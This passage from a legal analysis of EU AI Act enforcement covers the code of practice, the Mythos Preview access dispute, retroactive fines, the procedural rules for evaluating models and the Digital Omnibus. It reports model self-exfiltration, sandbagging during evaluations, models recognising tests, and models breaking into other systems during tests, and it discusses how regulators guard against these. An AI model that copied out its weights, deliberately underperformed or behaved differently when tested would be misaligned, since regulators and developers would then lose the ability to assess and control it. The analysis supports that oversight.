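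The European Commission also used the guidelines to give its own interpretation of how the definition of a serious incident, written for AI systems, applies to models. It counts a failure of the model that directly or indirectly causes one of the listed harms. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model or its infrastructure, including cyberattacks, theft of the parameters, and "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control.

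That last reading is broad and favours the Commission. The definition requires one of the listed harms, and a stolen copy of a model may not have caused any yet. The reading makes sense as a way to supervise the duty to keep models secure, but a provider that failed to report a theft could argue that the guidelines had widened the law.

Companies that signed the code received lighter treatment. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, a signatory that had not yet implemented everything would be acting "in good faith", and the AI Office would help it catch up instead of treating it as having broken its commitments. Some measures, such as stronger cybersecurity, take time. After August 2026, the Commission would focus on whether signatories followed the code, and it might reduce their fines.

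The European Commission expects developers that have not signed the code of practice to send the AI Office a report on how they comply, for example a "gap analysis" that compares their own measures with the code's. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists these reports among the documents to upload through its secure platform, EU SEND. These developers may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models than signatories do, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

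Orrick fairly objects that the Commission did not identify a legal basis for requiring such reports without first making a request. Article 53 obliges a provider to keep documentation and supply it when asked, but does not require a report comparing the company's practices with a voluntary code. The objection has mattered less since August 2026, because the AI Office can now formally request the same information under Article 91. It would still have to show that each request was necessary, and the fact that a company had not signed the code would be a weak reason on its own.

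### Who signed the code

The Commission and the member states' AI Board confirmed the code as adequate on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began. Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. At least one small company, Accexible, was on an earlier Commission list but is not on the current one. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but the Commission gives no reason for the change.

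Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025). That chapter is meant for the most dangerous models. xAI must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties, which apply to every model.

Meta refused to sign the code. It said publicly that the code restricted innovation and that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI", according to Euronews. The refusal did not exempt Meta from the Act. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of China's best-known model developers, is on the list of signatories.

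*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, since Meta did not sign and the Commission could not have penalised it in the first year even for a clear breach of the Act. But the prospect of more requests and larger fines did put pressure on companies, as the Commission intended. Lawfare argued in May 2026 that the AI Office should make the difference in how it treats signatories and non-signatories visible, so that Meta would have to choose between signing the code and facing heavier scrutiny.

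The promised leniency had little legal value to signatories in a year when nobody could be fined, but signing earned them goodwill for later. In return, the AI Office got information it could not yet demand, because signatories to the safety chapter agree to send it their safety frameworks and reports on their models. The signatories also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, so that they apply the code consistently.

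### Mythos Preview and the limits of asking

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first serious test of this arrangement. The model was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of organisations, none of them EU institutions, instead of releasing it to the public.

The Commission held talks with the company, but Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, told a European Parliament committee on 6 May that these had not led to access (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Sioli said the office's own analysis had found "significant capabilities", though that analysis must have relied on what Anthropic and others had disclosed. In the same week Anthropic declined to meet members of Parliament and officials from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly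 because the invitation came at short notice.

The Commission could only say what it would do once the AI Office's powers started in August. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos at that point. Sioli also hoped that Anthropic, as a signatory of the code, would take every precaution if it released the model more widely.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model with similar abilities, in a letter from George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for the company. The offer was shrewd and probably useful to the EU, but it also meant that what officials could examine depended on which company wanted to please them.

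Later that month, Commission officials prepared to visit San Francisco to question Anthropic and ask it to give the EU access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Anthropic eventually offered access to ENISA. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the two sides were still negotiating how ENISA could use the model securely, and an ENISA source said access was not yet confirmed.

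The August powers would have solved only part of this. Officials wanted to test the model for compliance and systemic risk, which Article 92 allows, but they also wanted to obtain it for European banks and hospitals to find security flaws in their own software, which Article 92 does not allow. The powers would also have depended on whether Anthropic had placed Mythos Preview on the EU market. A release does not have to be public to count, so one paying customer in the EU would probably have been enough. If every customer was outside the EU, Anthropic could have argued that the Act did not apply to the model, and Regnier's promise would have been hard to keep.

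The scientific panel could not have helped either, because it had no members until 1 June and could not send a qualified alert before August. By then Anthropic had released a newer model, Mythos 5.

Some people thought the alarm was excessive. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the same committee that companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair their software, and that advanced AI was "not security's doomsday", though he expected a few painful years. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* suggests that the limited release may show how developers will comply with the Act, by holding back their most advanced models until they have tested them and judged them safe. That may be right about safety, but it does not help a regulator outside the group to check the developer's judgement.

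The episode also raised doubts about whether the AI Office could have tested the model properly if it had received it. LaCasse cites an April Politico report that officials inside the office considered it understaffed and without enough authority to handle a major crisis. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen later told Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff had technical backgrounds. The think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

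In July 2026, less than a month before the powers began, the Commission presented an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. Roccia's *A view from Brussels* describes it as a direct response to what the newest models could do. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* promises a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity by the end of the year, and a "blueprint" for deciding who in Europe gets access to advanced models and on what terms. A separate effort to build up the EU's capacity to evaluate models would be ready only in 2027, so the legal power to test models took effect before much of the necessary equipment was ready.

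### Whether the Commission can fine first-year breaches

No court has decided whether a provider can now be fined for something it did between August 2025 and August 2026. Article 101 allows a fine if a provider "infringed" the Act but sets no earliest date for the infringement. Under the guidelines, the power to fine starts on 2 August 2026, but that could refer to the date of the fining decision or the date of the conduct. The limitation periods in the procedural regulation do not settle the question, because they govern only how long the Commission may wait.

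A provider fined for a breach during this period would rely on Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence. The Court of Justice applies the same principle to competition fines, so it would very probably apply it here. In December 2025, the Act already required providers to publish a training summary, but the article that allows fines for breaking that duty did not yet apply, so any fine for a breach at that time would be heavier than the penalty then in force.

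The Commission's best answer is that the ban on retroactive penalties protects people from penalties they could not foresee, and a provider could foresee this one. The duty already bound the provider, and Article 101, including the amounts, had been public since July 2024. The Commission could cite *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), in which the Court upheld a fine on a steelmaker for a cartel that breached a treaty that had since expired. The Court considered it important that the law had clearly defined both the infringement and the penalty beforehand. On this view, Article 113 postponed the Commission's power to impose fines but not the provider's liability.

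I don't think that case helps the Commission much.

The old treaty already allowed fines when the steelmaker joined the cartel, but in the AI Act lawmakers expressly excluded Article 101 from the provisions that applied early, although they let the rest of the penalties chapter apply. A provider that read the Act in December 2025 could reasonably conclude that it faced no fine yet. Because courts also read penalty rules narrowly, the provider should win if its breach began and ended before 2 August 2026.

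Many breaches continue past 2 August 2026, when Article 101 began to apply. If the provider of the October 2025 model still had no training summary on that date, it was still breaking the law. EU law generally allows a new rule to govern the future effects of an existing situation, so a fine for the period from that day onwards is not retroactive. The same applies to a missing copyright policy, an unwritten technical file or poor security that has not been fixed.

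The next question would be how much of the breach counts toward the fine. Suppose the provider released its model on 15 October 2025 and published the summary on 15 November 2026. It was in breach for thirteen months, but only the last three and a half fall after the powers began. Because the size of a fine depends partly on duration, counting all thirteen months could increase it. The Commission might cite *Rohlena v. Czech Republic* (2015), in which the European Court of Human Rights allowed a conviction for a continuing offence to include acts from before that offence existed. But those acts were already punishable under other criminal provisions, whereas a missing summary in 2025 was not punishable under Article 101. It would be safer for the Commission to count only the later months and use the earlier ones as evidence that the provider knew about its duty and had plenty of time to meet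 it.

Some duties fall between these cases. A developer that reported a serious incident in April 2026, three months late, ended its breach before the powers began, but one that still had not reported it in August was probably still in breach. Similarly, the Commission would struggle to fine the developer behind the hypothetical Dutch travel assistant for an untested update released in March and replaced in June. If the untested version were still on sale in August, the failure to test it would be ongoing.

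The Commission can still ask about the first year despite the ban on retroactive penalties. A request under Article 91 is a means of investigation, not a punishment, so the Commission can demand test results from November 2025 if it needs them to assess compliance now. A provider that gives a misleading answer commits a new infringement on the day it replies. Corrective measures under Article 93 also govern future conduct, so the Commission can require a provider to repair a fault that dates from 2025 even if it cannot fine anyone for causing it.

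## July 2026: procedural rules and a wider remit

On 20 July 2026, the European Commission adopted the procedural regulation that governs how it tests models and handles fining cases. The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, eight days after the Commission's powers over model providers began. The delay probably made little difference, because the Commission could already send requests for information under Article 91. The Digital Omnibus, which became law in July, gave the AI Office stronger powers over some products that contain general-purpose models.

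The Commission had published a draft of the procedural regulation on 12 March and taken comments until 9 April. CMS's client briefing *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) described the draft as combining broad powers of access with "tightly structured defence rights". Industry groups objected to both the access powers and the defence rights.

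### Access to a model

Article 92 mentions APIs, source code and "further appropriate technical means", and the procedural regulation specifies what those means can be. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". The regulation does not define system state. It presumably includes the hidden instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation starts, and the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. Testers might, for instance, change those values to weaken the signal that a model associates with being tested, and check whether it then behaves worse.

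A decision requesting access must specify the components, the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can also set a minimum speed, which matters because a provider that accepted only ten prompts an hour would need more than eleven years to answer a million. The provider must also make sure that no technical or other constraint "materially" impedes the evaluation.

The March draft included "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider", a phrase that PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) picked out as striking. AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected that this made the standard depend on each company's internal arrangements. It wanted the regulation to limit access to what was "necessary and proportionate". The Commission instead required access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation",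 which is a looser test, although the general principle of proportionality applies anyway. It also changed the phrase about employees to say that access "may include but is not limited to" what they have, so employee access is now an example and not a limit.

BSA, a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wanted the Commission to drop weights from the list (BSA, 2026). It argued that weights are a prime target for thieves, that regulators in other contexts tell developers to guard them closely, and that governments with weaker legal protections would demand the same access. It pointed out that the code of practice lets outside evaluators work through an API, on the developer's premises or on secure hardware. BSA also wanted source code removed, but that would have achieved little because the Act itself names source code.

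In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) defended the list on behalf of the Future of Life Institute. His main example was a test of OpenAI's o3 model by METR, an independent evaluation group. METR had warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning the model might have deliberately performed below its ability without the testers noticing. Testers can easily miss this if they see only a model's answers.

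BSA's security argument is strong against handing over a copy of the weights, but much weaker against letting testers examine them on the provider's servers. The regulation permits either. Inspection on the provider's servers would give the Commission most of what Uuk wants at much lower risk, but the regulation doesn't require the Commission to prefer it.

Uuk also asked for explicit access to versions of a model without its safety measures, which show what the model could do if someone removed those measures. The Commission did not add this, but it can still argue that such a version is among the elements "necessary" for the evaluation, especially if the provider's own safety staff use one. The provider might answer that this version is not the model it placed on the market.

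The final text does not solve a practical problem with the hosting provision. As BSA explained, many providers run their models on other companies' servers and may have no right to let officials in. An open model may run on thousands of servers that its developer does not know about. BSA wanted the Commission to limit the provision to infrastructure that the provider owns or controls. Even without that limit, a provider that asked its cloud company for access and was refused probably could not be fined, because fines require intention or negligence.

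### Logging of the Commission's tests

A provider that can read the Commission's prompts could train its model to pass the test, or recognise the testers' account and serve it a safer version. The regulation therefore lets the Commission require the provider to disable any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

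Uuk welcomed this power, while both industry groups wanted it deleted. CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, argued that developers need logs to keep a model secure, as Article 55 requires, and that data protection or financial regulators may also require them. BSA added that without logs a provider could not check whether testers had used its source code or weights only for the evaluation. It suggested that the two sides agree on a logging protocol for each evaluation.

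The Commission kept the power but narrowed it slightly. The draft would have let it order a provider to "disable and remove" logging, but the final text lets it order the provider only to disable it. The provider can leave the software in place and switch it on again afterwards.

The two sides seem to have different kinds of access in mind. When testers send prompts through an API, logs would reveal the test, and the testers could steal little. When testers have direct access to the model's weights, failing to record the session is a serious security risk, and a record of who copied which file would reveal little about the test. The words "to the extent necessary" allow the Commission to treat these cases differently, and a provider could argue that the Commission must do so.

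### Independent experts

The Commission can choose outside testers in three ways. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and keep a list of suitable people, from which it can appoint someone without a new selection. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire testers under the EU's ordinary rules for public contracts.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. None of these automatically disqualifies an expert.

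Uuk compared this with stricter rules elsewhere. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and the European Food Safety Authority asks for declarations covering the past five years. He accepted that such rules would leave too few AI testers for now. He suggested that experts should be able to come straight from a developer until August 2028, and that after that a conflict of interest in the previous 12 months should exclude them. He also wanted experts not to take jobs with model providers for 12 months after an appointment, so that nobody would write a lenient report in the hope of being hired.

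The final text adopts some of this. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can end an appointment if an expert's independence is in serious doubt or the expert fails to protect confidential information. The text does not restrict later employment, which is the more worrying omission because experts cannot declare a job offer they have not yet received. The Commission could still write a restriction into its contracts.

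CCIA Europe was worried about experts with ties to a competitor, and about one expert testing several rival models and passing secrets between their providers. Providers can now submit reasoned observations about an expert, and the Commission must consider the evaluations that the expert has previously done for it. But the observations don't pause the evaluation, and they can lead to an expert's removal only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert lacks the required expertise or independence. The clause on removal refers to the wrong paragraph, presumably because a new one was inserted late in the drafting.

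CCIA Europe's objection to appointing panel members is less convincing. It said the Act does not task the panel with conducting evaluations, but Article 92 expressly allows the Commission to choose experts from the panel. Still, a member who voted to send an alert about a model has already taken a view on it and should probably not test it.

### The path of a fining case

The regulation does not set a deadline for the whole investigation or require the Commission to announce that it has opened proceedings. A typical case would go as follows:

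1. The AI Office learns of a possible infringement from its own monitoring, a complaint, a national authority or a qualified alert.
2. It may hold a structured dialogue, demand information or test the model. The Commission does not have to open fining proceedings first.
3. If the matter is urgent and an infringement seems likely, the Commission may order interim measures. It can do this only before it opens proceedings.
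4. The Commission opens proceedings with a view to a fine.
5. It sends the provider its preliminary findings, which state its case.
6. The provider may ask for access to the Commission's file.
7. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in at most 50 pages.
8. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case by a decision. If the case began with a downstream provider's complaint, it must hear the complainant before closing it.
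9. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU courts.
10. Once the decision is final, the Commission has five years to collect the money, and longer if it takes steps to enforce payment.

The Commission may skip the second and third steps if it already has enough evidence, for example because a provider has plainly never published its training summary.

### Replying to the Commission's case

The March draft gave providers at least 14 days to answer the preliminary findings. CCIA Europe asked for four weeks, the minimum in EU competition cases, and up to two months in complex cases. The Commission settled on 21 days. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

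The 50-page limit did not change, even though CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to be able to waive it. At the maximum of 4,700 characters a page, that allows about 39,000 words. Evidence in annexes does not count towards the limit if it is proportionate. A provider is therefore more likely to run short of time than of pages, particularly if it has to repeat the Commission's tests to find out what went wrong in them.

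The regulation provides only for a written reply. BSA wanted a right to an oral hearing and an independent official to settle procedural disputes, as in competition cases, but the Commission added neither. An oral hearing would help in a dispute over testing, because a provider's engineers could answer questions about the set-up directly. The Commission can presumably still invite a provider to a meeting, but the provider cannot insist on one.

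### Access to the file

After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the provider can get every document mentioned in them, with business secrets blacked out. The rest of the file is normally open only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the provider hires and names in advance. These advisers see the documents without redactions but may not tell the provider what is in them. The Commission can require them to read some or all of the file at its premises.

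These advisers must not be employees of the provider. If one of them joins the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, the Commission must be told promptly and assured that the adviser no longer has the documents.

This arrangement protects third parties, such as a rival that has told the Commission how it tests its own models. It also makes it harder for the provider to defend itself. The engineers who built the model are the most likely to notice a flaw in a test, but they may see only a redacted version of the evidence. An outside expert would have to spot the flaw without showing the engineers the document. The expert has a week after getting access to ask the Commission for a version the provider may read, but the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

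The provider's time to reply could also run while its advisers are still reading the file, because the regulation does not link the two periods. The Commission must have "due regard" to the right to be heard when it sets a deadline, so it should allow for that reading time when the file is large.

Neither the provider nor its advisers can see internal documents of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities, which could lead to a dispute over test results. For example, if an expert ran ten tests and the preliminary findings mention only the two that the model failed, the provider will want to see the other eight. In competition cases, the Commission discloses the results and methodology of studies it commissions, and it would find it hard to defend a different practice here.

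CCIA Europe raised the opposite concern, because its members may also be the companies whose documents are on the file. A company that claims confidentiality may get only one week to object before the Commission discloses the information. If it objects, the Commission can override the objection with a reasoned decision, which takes effect after at least another week. CCIA Europe wanted extensions for large sets of documents. The regulation keeps the one-week limit, and its general rule on extensions covers only providers' requests to extend deadlines that the Commission itself has set.

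Uuk pointed out that a small company building on a provider's model could face higher prices, worse access or the end of its contract if the provider learned of its complaint. He asked for a rule making complainants' identities confidential by default. The final text has no such rule, and anyone who volunteers documents to the Commission agrees that the Commission may disclose them through the file. To keep its name confidential, a complainant would have to argue that it counts as "other confidential information".

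### Closing, reopening and time limits

The Commission can reopen a closed case, so closure does not end the risk for a provider. The March draft allowed reopening "at any time", and CCIA Europe wanted to restrict it to cases with significant new evidence. The Commission deleted "at any time", but this changed little because its list of reasons for reopening begins with "including", which leaves room for reasons not listed.

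The limitation period is a better safeguard. The Commission must impose a fine within five years of the conduct or, if the conduct continues or recurs, within five years of its end. But any step the Commission takes in its investigation restarts the five years. The regulation's examples are a request for information, a request for access to a model, an invitation to a structured dialogue, and the opening of proceedings. The overall limit is ten years, plus any time the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

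If a developer stops breaching the Act on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until 1 October 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends a request for information on 1 June 2031, it restarts the five-year period, which then ends on 1 June 2036. A further request in 2035 would extend the period only to 1 October 2036, when the ten-year limit expires.

CCIA Europe wanted each step to pause the period instead of restarting it, and wanted the list of steps to be complete. Uuk thought the system appropriate because complex investigations take time and competition law works similarly. It is odd that an invitation to talk is enough to restart the period, because the Commission could gain five years with a single letter. A gap of several years between steps would at least help a provider argue in court that the investigation had taken unreasonably long.

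After ten years, the model would almost certainly be obsolete, and the people who trained it might be working for another employer.

### Interim measures

Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures against a model's provider, including keeping the model off the market. The Commission needs a prima facie finding that the provider has infringed the Act, meaning that an infringement looks likely on the evidence so far. The case must also be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

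Suppose a developer sells a model with systemic risk without having done any adversarial testing, and criminals use it to break into hospital networks. Article 93(1)(b) would require the Commission to evaluate the model before asking for better safeguards, but Article 5(3) would let it cite the missing tests and order the developer to stop supplying the model at once. If the developer had done all the required tests but failed to foresee the attacks, there would be no apparent infringement, and the Commission would have to use its power under Article 93(1)(c) to restrict the model.

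CCIA Europe wanted the Commission to delete Article 5(3), arguing that an order against one model could disable all the products that use it, and that such orders might be unworkable for open models. Uuk strongly supported the article, arguing that a model's failures can quickly spread to the many products that use it. Both are right about the effects on those products, so the Commission would need to compare the harm from leaving the model available with the harm to businesses and their customers from switching it off.

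Uuk also asked the Commission to confirm that interim measures apply to models already on the market, and to allow them after proceedings have opened. The Commission left the provision as it was in March. The lack of confirmation should not matter much, because the Act defines "making available" broadly enough to include continued supply. The restriction on timing is harder to understand, because testers may discover something alarming only after the Commission has opened proceedings, when it can no longer use Article 5(3). The article also sets no maximum duration for an order and does not say what happens to it once proceedings begin.

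CCIA Europe criticised the lack of a right to be heard. Article 94 of the Act probably provides one, although in an emergency the hearing could take place after the order.

### Whether the Commission could create this power

The AI Act does not expressly allow interim measures against model providers. The Commission introduced them through an implementing act, and CCIA Europe argues that such an act cannot go beyond the law it implements.

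The legal test supports that argument. In *Parliament v Commission* (2014), a case about a European job-search network, the Court of Justice held that an implementing act may add detail to a law but may not amend or supplement it. The procedural regulation cites as its legal bases Article 92(6) of the AI Act, which covers the arrangements for evaluations, and Article 101(6), which covers arrangements and procedural safeguards for fining proceedings. An order to take a model off the market is not part of an evaluation, and it is hard to describe as a safeguard for the company that receives it. By definition, the Commission also issues it before fining proceedings begin. The regulation's preamble explains most of its other provisions but does not mention interim measures.

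The Commission's best precedent is *Camera Care* (1980). A British camera shop asked the Commission to make the manufacturer Hasselblad resume supplies while it investigated a possible breach of competition law. The law in force at the time did not mention interim measures. The Court held that the Commission could order them anyway, because its power to end infringements would be ineffective if the damage was done before it reached a decision. The measures had to be urgent, temporary and necessary to prevent serious harm, and the Commission had to hear the companies.

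The reasoning fits AI models well, but since 1980 lawmakers have written interim measures expressly into competition law and into the EU's main laws on digital platforms. They could have done the same in 2024 but left these measures out of the chapter on models. They also didn't add them in the Digital Omnibus, which they signed twelve days before the Commission adopted the procedural regulation.

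The Commission could instead argue that Article 5(3) creates no new power. Article 93(1)(c) already lets it ask a provider to restrict a model, apparently without an evaluation, and Article 5(3) might only describe how it does so in urgent cases. This argument is more promising, and it would also solve a problem with penalties. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores a measure under Article 93 but does not mention interim measures, so if Article 5(3) were a separate power, a provider could perhaps ignore an order under it without risking a fine.

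The weakness is that Article 101(6) does not authorise the Commission to write rules for Article 93 either. The Commission would still be prudent to base an order on Article 93(1)(c) as well as Article 5(3), because the order could then survive even if a court struck down Article 5(3). An order based on Article 5(3) alone would be at real risk, and a provider could challenge the article's validity in the same case as the order.

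Uuk also asked the Commission to set the missing grounds and maximum amounts for periodic penalties in the procedural regulation. The Commission did not do so, and the same limits on implementing acts suggest that it was right not to.

### Exclusive powers over some AI systems

For AI systems, lawmakers settled such questions in the legislation itself. Member states' ambassadors confirmed the Digital Omnibus compromise on 13 May 2026, according to the Council of the EU, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted its position on 16 June. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) entered into force on 27 July.

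The 2024 text already let the AI Office supervise a system whose provider had also developed the underlying model. The new Article 75 gives the AI Office exclusive competence over such systems, so national authorities can no longer supervise them. It also applies when different companies in the same corporate group develop the model and the system. Otherwise, a group could have moved its chatbot to national supervision by assigning it to a sister company.

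The AI Office also becomes the sole authority for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. These are services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The rule applies regardless of who made the underlying model, so if a designated shopping site builds an assistant on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the assistant.

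Some systems built on a provider's own model stay with other authorities because specialists already supervise them:

- systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys;
- systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as power grids;
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions;
- high-risk systems used in the administration of justice.

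As the article is drafted, these exceptions do not apply to systems in very large platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor remains responsible for systems that EU institutions use.

The exclusive competence covers the companies that make these systems but not most of their customers. If an employer uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, a national authority supervises the employer. An authority that suspects the chatbot's maker of an infringement can ask the AI Office to act. The AI Office must reply within four months and give reasons if it refuses.

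### Inspections, commitments and daily penalties

The AI Office has more powers over these systems than the Commission has over models. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can get police help if the company obstructs them, and they must ask a judge for permission where national law requires it. The AI Office can also order a company to preserve documents and can recover the costs of its work from a company that breaks the rules.

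Article 75b lets a company offer commitments to settle any suspected infringement, whereas the equivalent rule for models covers only systemic risks. If the company breaks a binding commitment, the AI Office can fine it, which the rules on models do not clearly allow. The AI Office must also publish its decisions on commitments and infringements. Uuk had asked for published summaries of model evaluations, but the procedural regulation does not require them.

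Fines follow Article 99. The maximum is 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for banned practices, and 3% or €15 million for most other infringements. The higher figure applies to most companies, and the lower figure to small ones.

The AI Office can add a periodic penalty for each day that a company refuses to cooperate or obey a decision. The daily maximum is 5% of the "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", which is poorly worded because it could mean 5% of a whole year's turnover. For a company with OpenAI's 2025 revenue, that would be more than $650 million a day. Lawmakers surely meant 5% of average daily turnover, or about $1.8 million.

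Even on that reading, a company that refused for a whole year would pay 5% of its annual turnover in daily penalties, on top of any fine. Model providers most likely face no daily penalties.

The Omnibus sets a five-year limitation period for these cases and leaves the details to an implementing regulation. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that the draft lists six investigative steps that would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years. Companies would see the file only through outside advisers.

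### One chatbot under two sets of rules

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT and the GPT model inside it, so the AI Office supervises both, but with different powers.

| | GPT model | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary and, if the model has systemic risk, safety duties | Transparency towards users, no banned practices, and further duties for any high-risk use |
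| Investigation | Requests for information and testing | The same, plus inspections of premises |
| Procedure | Procedural regulation | Articles 75a to 75d, with further rules still in draft in October 2026 |
| Highest fine | 3% or €15 million | 7% or €35 million for banned practices, 3% or €15 million for most other breaches |
| Daily penalties | Apparently none | Up to 5% of average daily turnover, on the sensible reading |
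| Publication of decisions | Not required by the procedural regulation | Required for infringements and commitments |

A product that another company builds on a model has a different supervisor from the model itself. When a bank builds an assistant on GPT, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the assistant. A national authority would also supervise a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI itself sold for controlling a power grid.

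One fault can lead to two cases, for example when a company adds an image generator to its chatbot and users find that it will undress people in ordinary photographs. Since 2 December 2026, the Omnibus has banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

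The AI Office could treat the chatbot as a banned system. It could inspect the company's European offices, order the company to fix the chatbot, fine it up to 7% of turnover and impose daily penalties until it complied. The AI Office could also investigate the model. If the model has systemic risks, its provider should have assessed and reduced them, and could be fined separately, up to 3% of turnover, for failing to do so. The company would no doubt argue that both cases punish the same conduct, so the AI Office would have to show that releasing an unsafe chatbot and failing to assess the model were different infringements.

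In most cases of this kind, the AI Office will probably find it easier to use the rules on systems, because it would not have to show that the images posed a systemic risk at EU level and would have better means of getting evidence.

That evidence might also help the AI Office investigate the model. Under the Omnibus, the Office may use what it collects about a system only for the purposes of the AI Act, but the rules on models are part of the same Act. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use documents from an inspection as evidence in an unrelated case, but could open a new investigation because of what it had happened to learn. If inspectors looking into a chatbot found an email about a skipped safety test of the model, the Commission could request the test records from the provider under Article 91.

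The AI Office must state the subject and purpose of each inspection, so it could not inspect the chatbot's maker as a pretext for searching for documents about the model. Its right of entry also applies only within the EU, and many leading developers keep their research teams in California.

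## August to December 2026: the first use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers over model providers began. It later sent formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the two companies' replies and had announced no proceedings against either.

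### The requests of 24 August

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, made the requests public in an interview two days later. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, and more than 30 companies received questions about EU copyright rules. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier later described the same two sets of questions and said the copyright set also covered transparency.

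The AI Office asked how developers protect their models from cyberattack and guard the physical infrastructure that holds them. Virkkunen said the aim was to prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. The mention of AI fits the Commission's guidelines, which treat it as a serious incident when a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. The AI Office also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

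The questions about outside evaluators go somewhat further than the Act, which requires providers to test their most capable models but not to let outsiders test them. The code of practice requires outside testing in most cases. A company that has not signed the code could answer that it does all its own testing. That would not in itself breach the Act, but the company might find it harder to show that its methods are state of the art.

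The copyright questions went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, or had not answered the AI Office's informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had earlier reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none. A missing summary is easy to prove, so the copyright strand could lead to a fine sooner than the safety strand, although the break-ins have had far more attention.

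Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them for months. Agence Europe, cited by Cornelißen, also reported that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. This fits the Commission's 2025 promise to go easier on companies that cooperated. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

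*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm acts as the EU representative of model providers from other countries, gives the best description of the request. The AI Office assumed that a provider had already worked out whether its model was general-purpose and whether it had systemic risk, drafted the documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler's firm sells help with such requests and so has an interest in making them sound demanding, but it also saw firsthand how the AI Office's approach changed from the "very cooperative" first year.

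The AI Office titled the document "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a simple request without being fined, although a misleading answer is punishable. The Commission has to adopt a formal decision to compel a reply. Article 91 of the AI Act does not distinguish between simple requests and requests made by formal decision.

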